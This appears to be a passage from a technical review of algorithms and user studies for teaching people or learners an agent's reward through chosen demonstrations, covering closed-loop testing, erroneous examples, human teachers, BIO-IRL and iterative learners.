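The method was tested on 216 participants, 4 of whom were removed as outliers. Half saw demonstrations chosen with the new alternatives and half with the one-action alternatives. Within each half, some participants also learned about the features a few at a time. Everyone saw the same number of demonstrations: five in two of the games and seven in the other.

| Alternatives considered | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
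|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action | no | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Person's expectations | no | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Person's expectations | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Taking expectations into account raised performance on the hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) and lowered it on the easy ones from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002), with no significant effect overall. It also took people more mental effort. Lee and his co-authors suggest that the first demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. The loss on easy tests may also come partly from an adjustment to the method. The whole loss occurred in the group in the third row of the table. In two of the three games, that group saw demonstrations with 70% of the maximum gain, because the unmodified method would have needed fewer demonstrations than the other groups saw.

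### Testing people as they learn

A teacher who plans every demonstration in advance can't tell when a person has misunderstood one. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests between the demonstrations. They needed a different model of the learner because half-space constraints can't represent someone who fails a test on something they were supposed to have learned.

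The new model is a particle filter, a large set of possible rewards, each with a weight. The teacher reweights all of them after each demonstration or test answer. Rewards consistent with a constraint count equally, and the others lose weight exponentially with their distance from it. Violating one constraint doesn't permanently eliminate a reward, so later answers can raise its weight again.

The analysis covered 204 participants, who learned two games in one of three ways. One group only watched demonstrations. Another took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they got it wrong. A third group also received an extra demonstration after a mistake, followed by more tests until they answered correctly. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 in the delivery game and 22 in the skateboard game.

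Lee and his co-authors measured regret, which is how much less reward a person's answer earned than the best path. It averaged 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and 0.24 with the full programme. Only the difference between 0.42 and 0.24, a reduction of 43%, was significant (p = 0.027). Most of the reduction came from the harder skateboard game, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

This is the best result so far for teaching people with methods of this family, but it provides little evidence about how the choice of demonstrations affects learning. People in the full programme practised drawing paths and got corrections, while those who only watched did neither before the final test, so practice alone could explain much of the gain. The groups also didn't differ in how well they felt they understood the agent, so a learner's sense of understanding is a poor guide to when to stop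 teaching.

In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Rithika Narayan showed people wrong paths, modeled on school lessons in which pupils correct a flawed solution. Narayan reused the 2024 curriculum and took the most common mistakes from its data. In each test during the lessons, 14 people predicted the robot's path, 13 predicted it and explained their reasoning, and 12 saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. A wrong path adds nothing for a half-space learner who already knows the whole equivalence class, but it might help a person by showing the tempting alternative next to the right answer.

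Narayan's experiment did not support any of its six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly on a test straight after the lessons (p = 0.53) or on a second test 24 to 36 hours later (p = 0.87), which 30 of the 39 people returned for. Between the two tests, the average number of correct answers rose in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the third. Narayan had hoped for this pattern, but it was not significant (p = 0.59), and with only 8 to 12 people per group, it is weak evidence.

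Two coders sorted 363 written explanations from 25 people. Of these people, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and trade-offs, and only 2 mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The people who reasoned about rewards also did better than most of the others. So the assumption that people infer a reward looks roughly right, at least in small games where people are told the features. The methods also assume that people draw every consequence from each demonstration and never forget it, and that assumption fails.

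### People as teachers

The same gap appears when people choose the demonstrations. In their 2012 study, Cakmak and Lopes paid 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 25 cents each to teach a simulated robot one of the four navigation tasks, and offered $4 to whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples. Participants clicked on a starting square and the program drew the optimal path from it, so the study measured only how well people choose where to start.

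Half of the participants read only an instruction to choose the most informative paths. The other half also read advice, based on the volume method, to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternatives are also good options.

| Task | Optimal teachers without advice | Optimal teachers with advice | p-value for the region left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | below 0.05 |
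| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.06 |

Five of 40 people taught optimally without advice, and 17 of 40 did with it. Cakmak and Lopes don't report a test of the pooled numbers, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

The paper's text and table differ on which task showed a significant effect on the remaining region. In the text, the effect is significant only in Task 3, with a positive trend in Tasks 2 and 4, but in the table the significant result is in Task 2. The table is probably right, because its averages and standard deviations for Task 2 give a t-value close to the printed 2.59, which is significant with samples of this size. In both, the effect is weakest in Task 1, where the two kinds of ground carry the same penalty and the advice has little to add.

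More than half of the people who read the advice still taught suboptimally. Common mistakes were assuming that the longest path is the most informative, starting very close to the goal, and giving too few demonstrations in the tasks with two goals. Some suboptimal choices were still good. In Task 2, three people who had read the advice started in the bottom left corner, and their paths passed through the junction where the agent chooses between the long light route and the short dark one.

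Cakmak and Lopes scored these teachers by the share of rewards that a half-space learner could not yet rule out. The 2021 study suggests that the same demonstrations may not be best for a human learner. Neither study had one person teach another, so it is unknown whether the advice would help in that case.

### Learners who know they are being taught

A learner can also get more out of a demonstration by asking why the teacher chose it. Brown and Niekum built such a learner, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). An ordinary Bayesian learner asks only how likely each demonstrated action would be under a candidate reward. BIO-IRL also asks whether a good teacher with that reward would have picked these demonstrations. For each candidate reward R, it does the following:

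1. Compute the optimal policy under R and the constraints that define its equivalence class.
2. Run the set-cover method as if R were the teacher's reward, and keep as many of its trajectories as the learner has actually seen.
3. Score the real demonstrations by how close the directions of their constraints are to those that define the class, and score the set-cover trajectories in the same way.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two scores as the gap.

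The learner then multiplies the ordinary likelihood by e^(−λ·gap), where λ is its confidence that the teacher chooses carefully. When λ = 0, the learner is an ordinary Bayesian learner.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a short chain of orange, white and black states in which the agent can move left or right. The learner's one demonstration fits several policies, and an ordinary Bayesian learner finds them all equally likely. BIO-IRL favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and better than white. If the teacher had always preferred black, its most informative demonstration would have started at the left end and gone all the way to the right, so not seeing that demonstration is evidence against that preference. BIO-IRL favours its chosen policy more strongly with λ = 10 than with λ = 1.

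They also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated table with a bin in each corner. A ball starts at one of a grid of positions (25 in the text, 36 in the figure caption), and the learner has to infer how much the teacher values each bin. For 50 random rewards, the set-cover method chose the demonstrations and the learners received them one at a time. BIO-IRL had a lower policy loss and chose fewer wrong actions than the ordinary Bayesian learner given the same demonstrations. This was a best case because the teacher used the same algorithm that the learner assumed.

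The assumption can mislead a learner whose teacher did not choose carefully. Suppose the true weights on the six-cell grid are −1 and −4, and the learner sees the path from the bottom right. A careful teacher with those weights would have started in the top right, so BIO-IRL counts the path as evidence against the true weights. Under weights of −1 and −2, no single path covers every needed constraint, and the path from the bottom right covers as many as any other. The learner therefore moves towards wrong weights, under which an agent in the top right should go straight through the grey cell. An ordinary Bayesian learner would only have remained unsure after seeing the same path.

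The absolute value in step 4 creates a smaller problem. Greedy choice is sometimes worse than the best choice, as with rooms A, B and C. If a teacher does better than the algorithm there by showing A and B, the learner still finds a gap under the true reward and judges that reward less likely.

BIO-IRL also has to run the set-cover method for each candidate reward, and a random walk through the rewards may visit thousands. Brown and Niekum reduce the work by storing the equivalence class and reusing it whenever the next candidate reward leads to the same policy.

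### Learners who update after each demonstration

A half-space learner ends up with the same region whatever order it sees the demonstrations in. Kamalaruban and colleagues teach a learner for which order matters, because it has a single current estimate of the weights and nudges it after every demonstration. It chooses actions at random, with better ones more likely, according to its current weights λ. When it sees a demonstration, it compares the features it would have expected to collect from the same starting state with those that the teacher collected, and moves the weights by a step of size η:

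new λ = λ − η·(μ(learner's policy) − μ(demonstration))

If the learner already collects the same amount of each feature as the teacher, the difference is zero, so the demonstration changes nothing. If it collects more of a feature than the teacher, the weight of that feature goes down.

For a teacher who knows λ, η and the target weights λ\*, the greedy choice is the demonstration after which the learner is closest to λ\*. Writing g for the difference in brackets, the teacher minimises

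η²·‖g‖² − 2η·(λ − λ\*)·g

The first term penalises demonstrations that move the learner too far, and the second rewards those that move it in the right direction. The score depends on where the learner is now, so the teacher can't plan the list of demonstrations in advance.

A small example, not from their paper, shows how this changes the choice. One room contains a star and a triangle, another contains a star and a circle, and the teacher always takes the star. The learner starts with weights of 0 for the star, 2 for the triangle and 0 for the circle. The target weights, in the same order, are 2, 0 and 0, and η is 1.

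| Demonstration | Distance to target after round 1 | Distance to target after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Star over triangle | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Star over circle | 2.55 | 1.42 |

The learner starts 2.83 from the target. The teacher first shows the star chosen over the triangle, then repeats that demonstration in the second round because the learner still values the triangle too highly. Set cover would show each room once and stop, since each supplies one needed constraint. That would leave this learner 1.42 from the target, almost twice as far as repeating the demonstration does.

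Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds a fixed number of demonstrations. The proof requires a teacher who can always find a demonstration that moves the learner almost exactly towards the target. The permitted deviation shrinks with the square of the allowed final distance between the learner and the target.

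This condition becomes severe when the goal is a good return rather than accurate weights. The bound on the lost return is proportional to √(d / (1 − γ)⁵), where d is the remaining distance. With γ = 0.95, rewards no larger than 1 and a single feature, the learner must be within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the target before the bound guarantees a loss below 1. A teacher with a finite list of demonstrations can rarely steer the learner that precisely. The theorem explains why adapting to the learner should help, but it doesn't predict how many demonstrations a real task needs.

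A teacher seldom knows a learner's weights or step size, so Kamalaruban and colleagues also designed a teacher that uses only a noisy estimate of the learner's current policy. In their simulated driving environment, it did nearly as well as the fully informed teacher, and both taught much faster than random demonstrations did.
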